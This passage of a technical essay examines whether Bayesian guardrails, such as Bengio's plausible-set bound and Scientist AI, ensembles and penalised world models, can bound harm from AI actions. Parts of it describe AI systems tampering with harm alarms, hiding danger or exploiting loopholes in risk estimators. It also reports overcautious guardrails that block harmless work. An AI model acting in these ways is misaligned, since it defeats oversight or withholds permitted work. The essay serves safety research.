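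The results of the plausible-set guardrail depended heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and the agent died often. Raising $\alpha$ increased the reward up to a point, but at the 10% limit, high values caused so many early deaths that the reward began to fall. With $\alpha$ close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward, even at the 10% limit. At intermediate values, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail based on the i.i.d. result was about as cautious as the plausible set with a low $\alpha$.

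The theorem gives no guarantee for the middling values of $\alpha$ in this range, where the agent earned a reasonable reward without constant explosions. The true list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so $\delta = 0.05$ requires $\alpha$ below $0.05/1{,}024$, or about 0.00005. Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.001, the guaranteed probability is zero.

When $\alpha$ is small enough for the theorem to hold, the plausible set at the first step contains all 1,024 theories, including the one in which every hidden digit is a one. An arm with five ones in its visible list has a mean reward of 2.5 averaged over the theories, but 5 under the all-ones theory, which makes an explosion about 80% likely. If the limit on the probability of an explosion is 10%, the agent may pull only arms with at most two ones. By a rough estimate, more than half of all episodes contain no such arm, so they end before the agent has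 done anything.

The experimenters also measured how often the bound held when an agent chose arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no blocking and no deaths. For larger values of $\alpha$, the bound held much more often than the theorem promises. But for arms with a true explosion chance of 0.5, large values of $\alpha$ usually led to an underestimate. The good overall record came from the less dangerous arms, where a guardrail matters less.

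The experiment's conditions are also close to ideal, because the true theory is always one of the candidates and there are only 1,024 of them, few enough to compute every weight.

### Overcaution, and deferring to a mentor

Overcaution is the first open problem that Bengio and colleagues list. They point out that a simple theory may fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict that a harmless action will cause harm. For example, a theory might make the same predictions as A about everything the engineers have done with the pump, but predict that the casing bursts the first time they change the lubricant. Past runs give no evidence against this theory, so if its prior weight is high enough, it stays in the plausible set forever and the engineers can never change the lubricant.

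They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help. The idea comes from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which describes an agent that is pessimistic about its whole policy. The agent takes the theories with the largest posterior weights until their combined weight is more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total. It then follows the policy whose worst expected reward over those theories is highest, which is a maximin rule.

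At any step the agent may defer to a mentor, who could be a person or an existing policy known to be safe. To decide whether to defer, it samples one theory of the world and one theory of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates the reward that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case reward is zero.

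Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's theories include both the true environment and the mentor's real policy. Under these assumptions, they prove that in the limit the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring tends to zero. So pessimism doesn't make this agent do nothing, which is the worry that the bandit experiment raises.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened, such as a burst casing. For any such event, imagine a copy of the true theory that is identical until the event occurs and gives zero reward forever after. The two theories predict the same data until then, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. By the same supermartingale argument as before, the true theory probably keeps most of its weight, so the copy probably does too. If $\beta$ is high enough, the copy stays among the theories the agent considers. Causing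 the event then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent either does something else or defers.

The theorem is appealing because nobody has to define the bad event in advance. It requires only a class of theories broad enough to include the doctored copy. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world model within given limits on computing time and memory.

The probability that the agent ever causes the event without a precedent is at most $1-\beta$ divided by the doctored copy's prior weight. If that weight is 0.001, guaranteeing a probability of at most 5% requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.99995. The same arithmetic made $\alpha$ so small in the bandit. Cohen and Hutter correctly suggest that a long period of mentor-led actions beforehand would raise the weight of the truth. But it can't change the ratio between the truth's weight and the doctored copy's, so the copy's weight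 stays small if the event takes a complicated theory to describe.

The theorem also applies to good events. A cure for a disease is unprecedented until someone finds it, so an agent with a high $\beta$ would leave finding it to its mentor.

For the pump, the mentor might be an experienced operator who sometimes runs it above the rated pressure and has good reasons to think this is safe. If A is true, each such run roughly halves C's weight, and after enough of them the agent can make such runs itself. If the operator never exceeds the rated pressure, C keeps its weight and the agent doesn't exceed it either. The agent relies on the mentor's knowledge instead of exploring dangerously itself, so the scheme is only as safe as the mentor.

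These results all describe the agent's behavior in the limit. Cohen and Hutter don't say how many steps the agent needs to match the mentor, or how many questions the mentor must answer along the way. They note that no such finite performance bounds are known for general environments, and that some kinds of bound are impossible because of traps, which are mistakes an agent can't recover from.

### Tampering with the record of harm

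The posterior is updated on records of harm, and records can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories that differ only in whether "harm" means that harm has occurred or that somebody or something has recorded harm. Suppose the pump has an alarm that logs every rupture. As long as the alarm works, the two theories make identical predictions, and the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. If the alarm ever fails, the log matches the second theory's predictions, and the first theory loses weight.

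The system cannot learn from even a flawless record that real ruptures are what matter. Under the theory that only recorded ruptures matter, an agent that disconnected the alarm would do no harm.

The plausible set gives some protection here. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the probability that the set contains both theories for as long as the alarm works approaches 1. If the theory about real harm also counts disconnecting the alarm as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to disconnect it. This protection ends once an attempt succeeds, because the new data are then evidence against the theory that the owner cares about.

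### Posteriors that nobody can compute

The analysis so far assumes exact posterior weights, which are easy to compute for three theories of a pump but out of reach for a serious model of the world. Bengio and colleagues suggest amortized inference, in which engineers train a neural network in advance to approximate the posterior so that it answers quickly when the system runs. They also acknowledge that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

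The set depends on theories with very little weight, which a sampler rarely draws. A theory with a weight of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 random draws. At a weight of 0.00005, the cut-off in the bandit, it takes about 60,000 draws to have a 95% chance of drawing the theory at least once.

Small errors in the weights can also change the bound a lot. For the pump at $\delta = 0.02$, C stays in the set because its weight of 0.01 is above the cut-off of 0.0067. If a neural network estimates the weight as 0.006 instead, C drops out and the bound falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so an error of 0.004 makes the run look fifty times safer.

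In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio is optimistic that more powerful computers could make the bounds tighter, because with more computation such estimators can converge on the true posterior for the data already at hand. But convergence in the limit doesn't give a bound on the error of any particular network, and the guardrail needs one. Bengio also asks how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Exact posterior weights would leave no approximation errors to find, but with approximate weights, a harder search is more likely to find an action whose risk the network underestimates.

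### Scientist AI

LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, is working on a design called Scientist AI, which would use a Bayesian predictor as a guardrail. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal case for it. The Predictor is a neural network that estimates the posterior probability that a plain-language statement is true. Its training data separate facts from claims, so a flat-earth society's pamphlet is entered as "the society stated this", and the network has to infer whether the statement is true. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it answers, because Bengio and colleagues think such a reward could teach it to steer events.

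The guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability $p$ of a specified harm, both if the system releases an answer and if it stays silent. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by at least a set threshold. Since $p$ is an estimate of the posterior probability, the test uses an average over theories rather than the most pessimistic plausible one.

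In the pump example, suppose the casing has a 0.001 chance of failing if the controller does nothing. Running above the rated pressure raises the log-odds of rupture by 1.9 under the posterior average, which puts the chance of rupture at 0.0068, and by 6.9 under C. A threshold of 3 would allow the run if the controller used the average and block it if it used C. The paper argues that an honest posterior already represents uncertainty about hazards, and that designers can set the threshold conservatively. This works when the posterior gives the hazard a fair amount of weight, but doesn't help much when that weight is 1%.

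Their main theorem addresses a separate worry, that training might produce a Predictor that systematically hides danger. It groups Predictors into bands with similar training loss. If at most a fraction $R$ of the Predictors in any band are dangerous before training, and training multiplies each band's dangerous fraction by at most $K$, then the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most $KR$. For example, if $R$ is one in a million and $K$ is 1,000, the bound is 0.1%.

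The proof takes a few lines of algebra. The main question is whether $K$ and $R$ are small, and according to the paper neither is directly computable in practice. To illustrate how small $R$ might be, the paper describes a chatbot guardrail that must wrongly pass 10,000 separate messages before a severe harm occurs. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be $10^{-20000}$. The theorem wisely doesn't assume independence, since a single blind spot about one kind of psychological harm could cause all the errors at once, and the probability would then be nearer 1%.

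The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own forecasts, so it doesn't cover a hazard to which the posterior gives too little probability. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues explicitly exclude honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computation, and leave open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. For the pump, a rupture under C would fall outside the guarantee.

Separating facts from claims partly protects against tampering. A maintenance report that the casing is sound enters the data as a claim, which the Predictor may treat as doubtful. But a direct measurement enters as a fact, so a sensor that someone has interfered with could still mislead the Predictor. The proposal relies on data-quality checks for such errors.

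*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a wider system, in which independent verification and operational controls supplement the predictor's warnings. That seems sensible, because Bengio, Richardson and colleagues require facts to be separated from claims but don't give a finished algorithm for doing so.

Even a perfect guardrail of this kind limits the risk of only one action at a time, and the total risk grows with each action. In the bandit, a 10% chance of explosion at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance over the episode. A pump that meets a 1% limit on every run can still have a 63% chance of rupturing within 100 runs. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore assume separately that the whole sequence of approved answers stays within an overall limit. They suggest that designers could divide that limit among the answers, but leave the details to future work.

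## What happens to Bayesian guarantees when no hypothesis is true?

Suppose the pump's true chance of rupture above the rated pressure is 0.1. Theories A, B and C are then all wrong, but their worst case, C's 0.5, is still a valid bound. The engineers now make 30 runs on a test rig, and three casings burst, which is the expected number. Bayes' rule moves the weights from 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to about 0.013 for A, 0.987 for B and 0.0001 for C. At $\delta = 0.05$, the evidence has removed C, the only theory that made the bound correct, and the plausible set now contains only B. The bound on harm is therefore 0.01, a tenth of the true risk.

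The supermartingale argument doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to a true theory and none of the theories here is true. The inverse of C's weight starts at 100 and averages 179 after one run.

### The posterior settles on the nearest theory

The theory with the lowest KL divergence, measured from the truth to the theory, wins. For a true chance of 0.1, the divergence per run is 0.367 nats for A, 0.144 for B and 0.368 for C. On average, each run changes the log ratio of two theories' weights by the difference between their divergences, so B gains about 0.22 nats per run on each rival and its weight tends to 1. B also wins for any other true chance between 1% and about 15%, and it understates the risk throughout that range. C loses because it gives each of the many safe runs a probability of only 50%, and the divergence doesn't account for which mistakes are dangerous.

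Berk proved in 1966 that, under certain conditions, the posterior for i.i.d. data concentrates near the theories in the prior's support that minimise the divergence from the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends this result to much larger classes of theories. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin showed by example in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) that concentration can fail even when the prior gives weight to every neighbourhood of the best theory.

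Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, drops the i.i.d. assumption. He requires that each theory's log-likelihood per observation settles to a limit, and that the prior meets several conditions on how it fits the process that generates the data. The posterior then concentrates on the theories whose divergence from the truth grows most slowly. He notes that conditions on the prior alone don't seem to be enough. This makes the result hard to use in a safety case, because nobody can check the other conditions without knowing the process.

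Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that collecting more data generally doesn't fix a wrong model. For smooth models, the posterior still narrows to a normal distribution, centred on the parameter value that brings the model closest to the truth. Its width is the one that would be right if the model were true, so a 95% credible set is no longer a 95% confidence set, even for that closest value.

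One guarantee does survive, because dominance holds for every theory $\nu$ in the mixture $\xi$, true or not. If $\nu$ has prior weight $w_\nu$, then

$$-\ln \xi(x_{1:n}) \le -\ln \nu(x_{1:n}) + \ln\frac{1}{w_\nu}.$$

On any data, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the best theory by at most the log of that theory's inverse prior weight. But this bound is relative to the best theory on the list, so if that theory is off by 0.144 nats on every run, the total error grows without limit.

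The theory nearest the truth can also fit ordinary outcomes well and be badly wrong about rare ones. If engineers model pressure spikes with a normal distribution, the nearest one has the same mean and standard deviation as the real spikes. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) calculate in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that a deviation of at least six standard deviations can be up to about 14 million times as likely under another distribution with that mean and standard deviation. They concede that this extreme case would look clearly non-normal after a moderate amount of data. A distribution with a normal-looking middle and somewhat fatter tails might not, even though it would make the large spikes that burst casings more likely than the normal model predicts.

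### A learner of coin flips in an alternating world

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives an example of a misspecified learner. The learner models its observations as independent flips of one coin, with a uniform prior over the coin's bias. The actual sequence alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. Let 1 stand for harm.

After $n$ flips with $h$ harms, the learner forecasts harm with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$, by Laplace's rule of succession. After any even number of flips, this forecast is exactly 0.5. The posterior's standard deviation is about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or 0.005 after 10,000 flips, so under the learner's model almost no epistemic uncertainty remains and the rest is aleatoric. But the true chance of harm at each step is 0 or 1, so the forecast is always wrong by about 0.5, and the log loss is about $\ln 2$ nats per flip.

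An owner with a 1% risk limit would avoid harm here, because a forecast of 0.5 blocks every run. But if the pump ruptures on exactly every 200th run, the same learner becomes sure that the chance of a rupture is 0.5% and approves every run, including those certain to end in one. Its estimate is correct as a long-run frequency, but only while the schedule stays the same. In the alternating case, an operator who started the machine only on even-numbered steps would cause harm every time, while the learner's forecast stayed near 0.5.

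Gelb also describes a sequence of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, for which the forecast never settles. At the end of each block, the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the outcome that won't appear in the next block, and each correction takes twice as long as the last. Shalizi's theorem doesn't apply to this sequence, because the log-likelihood per flip keeps oscillating.

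### Agents that are part of their world

The learner can handle the alternating sequence by adding a theory under which outcomes alternate, but Gelb argues that a real agent can't close the gap this way. An AI's hardware is part of its environment, so an exact theory of the environment would have to include the AI itself along with everything else. An agent can't specify a hypothesis with greater computational complexity than its own, a limitation she calls irreflexivity. The same limitation applies to an agent that modifies itself and needs a model of what it will become. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism partly in response to this problem, describes Bayesian agents as having a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

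A reader of the essay objected that a learner can identify a hypothesis without being able to compute it. For example, one function might give the size of the largest group of points in a network in which every pair is linked, and another the size of the largest group in which no pair is. Both are very hard to compute in general, but a learner who asks about a network with every possible link can tell them apart at once, because one answer is the number of points and the other is 1. A reply in the same discussion accepted the example but called it mostly immaterial, since no class of hypotheses is likely to be easy to specify, feasible to learn and broad enough to contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right, but it doesn't show that every narrower problem is unrealizable. Modelling a pump in a sealed test cell may be an exception.

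A true hypothesis is harder to include when the environment contains other agents. A Bayesian player in a repeated game learns to predict its opponents if its prior gives positive probability to what they actually do, a condition economists call a grain of truth. If the opponents are also Bayesian and choose their best responses, each player's hypotheses must include strategies that depend on the other players' hypotheses. The grain-of-truth problem, which Kalai and Lehrer posed in 1993, is to find a reasonably large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

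Solutions exist for small classes of strategies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) recounts an example from Kalai and Lehrer, a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a chosen round or until either player defects, and defects forever after that. Whatever a player believes about which round the opponent has chosen, its best response is in the class. For a long time, most published results on richer classes were impossibility results.

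*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) introduced a way round them, although Wyeth and colleagues later found that it hadn't fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Both papers use a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may themselves consult the oracle. A program could ask which of two outputs it is more likely to give and then give the other. The oracle avoids this contradiction by giving each answer with probability one half, which makes both outputs equally likely.

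With such an oracle, Wyeth and colleagues construct a class that includes every computable strategy and also the Bayes-optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. They prove that in any computable game, even one the players don't know, suitable learners in the class converge to nearly best responses. So realizability is logically possible for agents that model each other. However, the strategies are only limit-computable, meaning that a computer can produce approximations that converge to them, but nobody can tell how close the current approximation is. A verifier needs to know that, so the result doesn't give a guarantee for a real system.

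### When the posterior misses even the nearest theory

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested whether the posterior reliably finds the nearest theory in an ordinary regression. Their learner models the output as a weighted sum of inputs plus normally distributed noise, and averages over models with 0 to 50 inputs using standard priors. Its only false assumption is that the noise has the same variance everywhere.

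The experimenters tossed a fair coin for each data point. On heads, every input and the output were exactly zero. On tails, the output was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs plus noise with variance 1/20. The nearest theory in the class uses those four inputs with the correct coefficients and has noise variance 1/40, the correct average over heads and tails.

Half the data lay exactly on the line the learner was meant to find. These easy points caused the posterior to shift to models with more and more inputs, predict badly, and overstate its own accuracy. On data with constant noise, the same learner did very well.

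The mixture estimated the line poorly because it could lower its log loss by imitating the uneven noise. A single model must use one noise variance everywhere, but a mixture of overfitted models can forecast narrowly at the easy points, where its members agree, and widely elsewhere, where they don't. This gives it a better log loss than the single model closest to the truth.

The learner eventually recovered, but it needed far more data when the maximum was 100 inputs than when it was 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with no maximum it would never recover. They don't prove this, and an experiment can't test it. Grünwald and Langford proved inconsistency in 2007 for a more artificial classification problem. In their 2014 paper, Grünwald and van Ommen call their data "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave like this. Even one natural failure shows that a safety argument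 needs to check convergence to the nearest theory in each case.

### Brittleness

Owhadi and colleagues asked how much a slight change to the model can alter the posterior. They start with a model, a prior and a quantity of interest, such as the probability that a casing splits below its rated pressure. They allow every alternative model that moves each theory's distribution by less than a distance $\alpha$. One distance they use is total variation, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event.

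Their first theorem mainly requires that the largest probability any theory gives to a small interval shrinks to zero as the interval does, which is true of most continuous models. Then for every $\alpha > 0$, once the precision is high enough, the posterior estimates across all the permitted alternatives span at least the full range of values that the quantity takes across the original theories. This holds for any data and any number of observations. If the original theories put the chance of an early split anywhere from 0 to 1, then for almost any answer, some nearly identical model gives it.

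Two nearly identical models can lead a Bayesian learner to very different conclusions from a single measurement. In one example, the measurement is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first model is a family of distributions with a parameter $\theta$, where most of the probability moves towards 1 as $\theta$ does. The second is the same except that, for $\theta$ below 0.999, the probability is almost zero in a tiny gap around 0.5. Although the two families are practically indistinguishable, a learner using the first estimates the mean at 0.5 after the measurement, while a learner using the second concludes that $\theta$ is at least 0.999 and estimates the mean at nearly 1.

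The obvious objection is that the gap sits exactly where the measurement fell. Owhadi and colleagues reply that a worst-case analysis over a set of priors always picks the worst prior after seeing the data. This is fair if the guarantee is meant to cover every prior in the set. But an engineer who fixed the model before seeing the data could only have put a gap there by bad luck, so the theorem gives much less reason to worry about a single analysis done that way.

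They also show that limiting such gaps limits how much a learner can learn from data. In their example, the highest estimate of a probability before any data is 0.5, and every theory must give the observed data the same probability as a reference distribution, to within a given factor. If the factor is 1, the learner learns nothing from the data and the highest posterior estimate stays at 0.5. It rises to 0.8 for a factor of 2 and to 0.99 for a factor of 10. A tolerance of only 1% per observation raises it to 0.993 after 250 observations.

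However, a second paper by the same group, *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), notes that posterior values are robust if there are finitely many possible outcomes or if the set of priors has finitely many dimensions. Whether a pump bursts meets the first condition because it has only two possible outcomes. The pressure at which it bursts varies continuously, so it meets that condition only if the engineers record it coarsely.

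### Can a Bayesian repair the guarantee?

Bayesians have several replies to misspecification, which we can compare using the pump example. Suppose the true chance of rupture is 0.1 and the engineers have now made 100 runs on the rig, ten of which ended in a rupture.

| Method | Estimate or upper limit for the next run |
|---|---|
| Standard posterior over A, B and C | 0.010 |
| Tempered posterior, with the data at half strength | 0.010 |
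| Highest estimate over all priors that give each theory at least one in a million | 0.010 |
| Posterior with a 1% catch-all covering every fixed chance of rupture | 0.108 |
| B, with 5% of its probability free to go anywhere | 0.060 |
| B, with 10% of its probability free to go anywhere | 0.109 |

A tempered, or generalised, posterior raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, usually below 1, so the data have less influence and the posterior is more spread out. For the pump, $\eta = 0.5$ only halves the speed at which B takes over.

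Tempering helped much more in the regression. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method tries a range of values of $\eta$ and keeps the one with the lowest total log loss when a theory drawn at random from the tempered posterior forecasts each next point. SafeBayes was slightly worse than standard Bayes when the model was correct and far better when it was wrong. Grünwald had earlier proved that a time-averaged version converges on the nearest theory, provided that the prior gives enough weight to theories near it and that the ratios between the theories' densities are bounded. Normal noise models don't meet the second condition.

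Even if tempering succeeded completely, it would only find the nearest theory. In the regression, that theory has half the true noise variance at the difficult points. It puts the chance of an error beyond four of its standard deviations at about one in 16,000, but the real chance at those points is about one in 214. Tempering improved the predictions but doesn't bound the harm. Jewson also reviews methods that replace the log-likelihood with a loss that is less sensitive to outliers. These methods could be less safe, because a burst casing is an outlier among safe runs and would have less influence on the result.

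Enlarging the model class restores the bound if the larger class contains the true hypothesis. If the coin-flip learner gives the alternating theory a prior weight of one in a million, that theory has about 80% of the posterior after 20 flips. But in the regression, enlarging the class without including the truth delayed recovery, and Jewson warns that even some very complex models may be misspecified.

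The catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", is meant to include the truth without naming it. Bayes' rule can't update it until somebody states what probability it gives to the data. In the table it spreads its weight evenly over every fixed chance of rupture. It works there because the true chance is one of those, but only after ten casings have burst. Before any runs, this catch-all would have raised the pump's average risk from 0.0068 to about 0.0117, breaking the owner's limit because of a weight that somebody picked. If ruptures come on every 200th run, it fails as the coin-flip learner does, because it contains the same theories.

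Owhadi and colleagues prove a related result about priors whose theories all lie some distance from the truth. The posterior from such a prior can never converge to the truth, but it does converge if any fraction $\epsilon > 0$ of the prior's weight, however small, is moved to theories close to the truth. Whether the learner eventually converges therefore depends on what the catch-all contains, and the catch-all's weight affects only how long this takes.

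Model checking looks for misspecification directly. In a posterior predictive check, the analyst compares data simulated from the fitted model with the real data. Under B, ten or more ruptures in 100 runs have a probability below one in ten million, so the engineers would reject B at once. Whether a check finds a problem depends on the statistic used. The coin-flip learner passes a check on the number of harms, but within a dozen or so flips it fails a check on how often the outcome changes. No check on earlier runs would expose the pump that bursts only on its millionth run. Passing a check therefore puts no limit on the risk, though failing one is a good reason to stop.

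Robust Bayesian analysis computes the highest and lowest posterior estimates over a set of priors. This gives a worst-case bound over the priors the analyst declares, and it answers the worry that the equal starting weights were a convention. But in the table, every prior in a very wide set leads to the same wrong answer. All of these priors spread their weight over the same three theories, so their agreement is no evidence that the theories are adequate.

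To cover the truth, the set has to vary the theories themselves. Jewson lists one standard way, Huber's $\epsilon$-contamination, which lets a fraction $\epsilon$ of a theory's probability be redistributed in any way. B's upper limit on the risk becomes $(1-\epsilon) \times 0.01 + \epsilon$, which holds for the pump only if $\epsilon$ is at least about 0.091, so it fails at $\epsilon = 0.05$. The engineers can't confirm the right value from the data for conditions they haven't tested. For the alternating sequence, the forecast of 0.5 needs $\epsilon = 1$ to cover the steps where harm is certain. The bound is then 1 at every step, so the owner can't approve anything.

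## Does disagreement within an ensemble bound a learned model's error?

The engineers could write down three theories of a pump by hand, but nobody can write down a theory that predicts a robot's next camera image. Engineers instead train neural networks on data for such tasks. Computing an exact posterior over all possible networks is infeasible, so they usually train several networks, called a deep ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. If all the members make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so this method misses the error.

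### From several forecasts to one number

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) set out the standard ensemble method. Each member outputs a probability distribution, and training minimises a proper scoring rule, a loss that is lowest on average when the forecast equals the true probabilities. The members have the same architecture but, according to *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), differ in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, so they may settle on different solutions. The ensemble averages its members' forecasts. An ensemble of five needs about five times as much computation as a single network, both in training and in use.

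For a quantity such as pressure, the simplest measure of disagreement is the variance of the members' predictions. For an outcome such as rupture, the usual measure is the mutual information,

$$\hat I = H(\bar q) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(q_m),$$

where $q_m$ is the forecast of member $m$, $\bar q$ is the average forecast and $H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out a forecast is. The formula takes the total uncertainty and subtracts the part that the members attribute to chance. Suppose every member gives a rupture a 50% chance. Then $\hat I$ is zero and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half of the members are certain of a rupture and the other half are certain of a safe run, the average forecast is still 50%, but $\hat I$ is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, and the uncertainty is epistemic.

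*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) points out that the split between model uncertainty and randomness depends on what the engineers deploy. If they plan to deploy one member of the ensemble and don't know which is best, the disagreement measures their doubt about that choice. If they deploy the average as a single model, the disagreement becomes part of the average forecast's entropy, and a user who sees only that forecast can't distinguish the disagreement from randomness.

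An ensemble approximates a posterior if its members behave like independent draws from one. The average forecast then estimates the posterior average, and $\hat I$ estimates how much the next outcome would reveal about which theory is true. The recipe doesn't ensure that the members behave this way. It contains no explicit prior, and the 2016 paper presented it as a non-Bayesian alternative.

### Even exact samples would usually miss theory C

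In the best case, each member is an independent draw from the exact posterior on the pump, which gives A, B and C weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. An ensemble of five members omits C with probability $0.99^5$, or about 0.95. The engineers need 299 members to include C with 95% probability.

| Five members | Probability of this draw | Average chance of rupture | Standard deviation | Mutual information (nats) |
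|---|---|---|---|---|
| All A | 0.59 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Four A, one B | 0.30 | 0.0028 | 0.0036 | 0.0017 |
| Four A, one C | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Exact posterior, for comparison | | 0.0068 | 0.050 | 0.022 |

In more than half of ensembles, all five members are copies of A, so their disagreement is zero. Almost all of the posterior's standard deviation comes from C, so an ensemble without C shows less than a tenth of it. When an ensemble includes C, C gets a fifth of the weight instead of a hundredth, and the average chance of rupture is about 15 times too high. Using the most pessimistic member instead of the average doesn't fix this, because in 95% of ensembles that member is A or B and gives a chance of 1% or less.

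### Trained members are not independent draws

Trained networks are usually worse than independent draws because they share their data and architecture. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* warns that ensemble members that converge to highly correlated solutions give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong. If every member learns only from runs below the rated pressure, each has to extrapolate to higher pressures, and similar networks may do so in similar ways. Adding more similar networks doesn't help much. In a classifier test, *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) found that five diverse members gave a better epistemic signal than fifteen identically configured ones.

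Young proves that in some training regimes an ensemble's disagreement depends on the training procedure and not on the epistemic uncertainty. One such regime is training networks to output the posterior average directly, as in the amortized inference that Bengio and colleagues suggest. Each dataset has a single correct average, so with enough training every network outputs it. Five such networks for the pump would all put the chance of rupture at 0.0068, so their disagreement would be zero even though the engineers still wouldn't know whether A, B or C is true. In Young's experiments, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell by three orders of magnitude while the true value stayed flat.

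Young also analyses a model that fits its training data exactly but has some weight directions that the data don't constrain. Each ensemble member keeps its random starting weights along those directions. In the linear case, the variance of the members' predictions at an input $x$ is $\alpha^2 \lVert P_N x \rVert^2$, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the starting weights and $P_N x$ is the part of $x$ that the training inputs don't cover. Doubling $\alpha$ therefore quadruples the estimated uncertainty without any change in the data. With noise-free data, the formula also gives the exact Bayesian posterior variance under a prior on the weights with scale $\alpha$. So the ensemble samples a posterior here, but the scale of its prior is a training setting, probably chosen to make the network learn quickly.

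### Planners find the model's mistakes

A planner makes shared errors more dangerous because it runs many candidate action sequences through the model and picks the one with the best predicted result, which favours plans that the model overrates. This effect is called model exploitation. For example, if 1,000 plans are equally good and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error, the chosen plan will look about 3.2 standard deviations better than it is, on average.

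*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another while the true environment ranks them the other way round. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. The definition counts even a reversal between two policies of almost equal value, so this result is less serious than it sounds. The paper also derives a safe horizon, a planning length within which a planner can avoid a more relaxed form of exploitation.

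If the model's predicted cost is off by at most $e$ for every plan under consideration, the true cost of the plan the planner chooses is at most $2e$ above that of the best plan, because the model can underestimate the chosen plan's cost by $e$ and overestimate the best plan's by $e$. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves a result of this kind and points out that the usual training loss measures the average error over the training data, not the largest error among the plans.

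Latent world models compress images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predict how it changes. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) reports that standard planners sometimes end in adversarial plans on released models of this kind, and that the models can't detect such plans. A model that predicts reward accurately can still perform poorly. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compares five sizes of one released model on a simulated running robot. All five had small reward-prediction errors, but the robot's performance fell as the model's errors about the effects of actions grew. The largest model had nearly the best reward fit but the worst errors about the effects of actions, and its performance collapsed.

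### Penalising doubtful predictions

Exploitation is a particular risk in offline reinforcement learning, where a learner trains a policy inside a model built from a fixed dataset and can't collect new data to correct it. *MOPO* (2020) deals with this by lowering the reward wherever the model may be wrong:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the model's reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $u(s,a)$ is an upper bound on the model's error there, and $\lambda$ converts the error into lost reward.

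The argument behind its guarantee is short. Write $J(\pi)$ for the total reward a policy $\pi$ really earns, $\tilde J(\pi)$ for its penalised total in the model, and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ for the expected total of $u$ along its path in the model. If $u$ is a valid bound and $\lambda$ is large enough, the penalty cancels any overestimate, so $\tilde J(\pi) \le J(\pi)$ for every policy. The learner picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest penalised total, so for any other policy $\pi$,

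$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde J(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde J(\pi) \ge J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi).$$

The factor of 2 allows for the penalty and for the possibility that the model underestimates how well $\pi$ performs. The learned policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that stays where the model is accurate. The first inequality matters most for safety because it means the real result is no worse than the penalised forecast.

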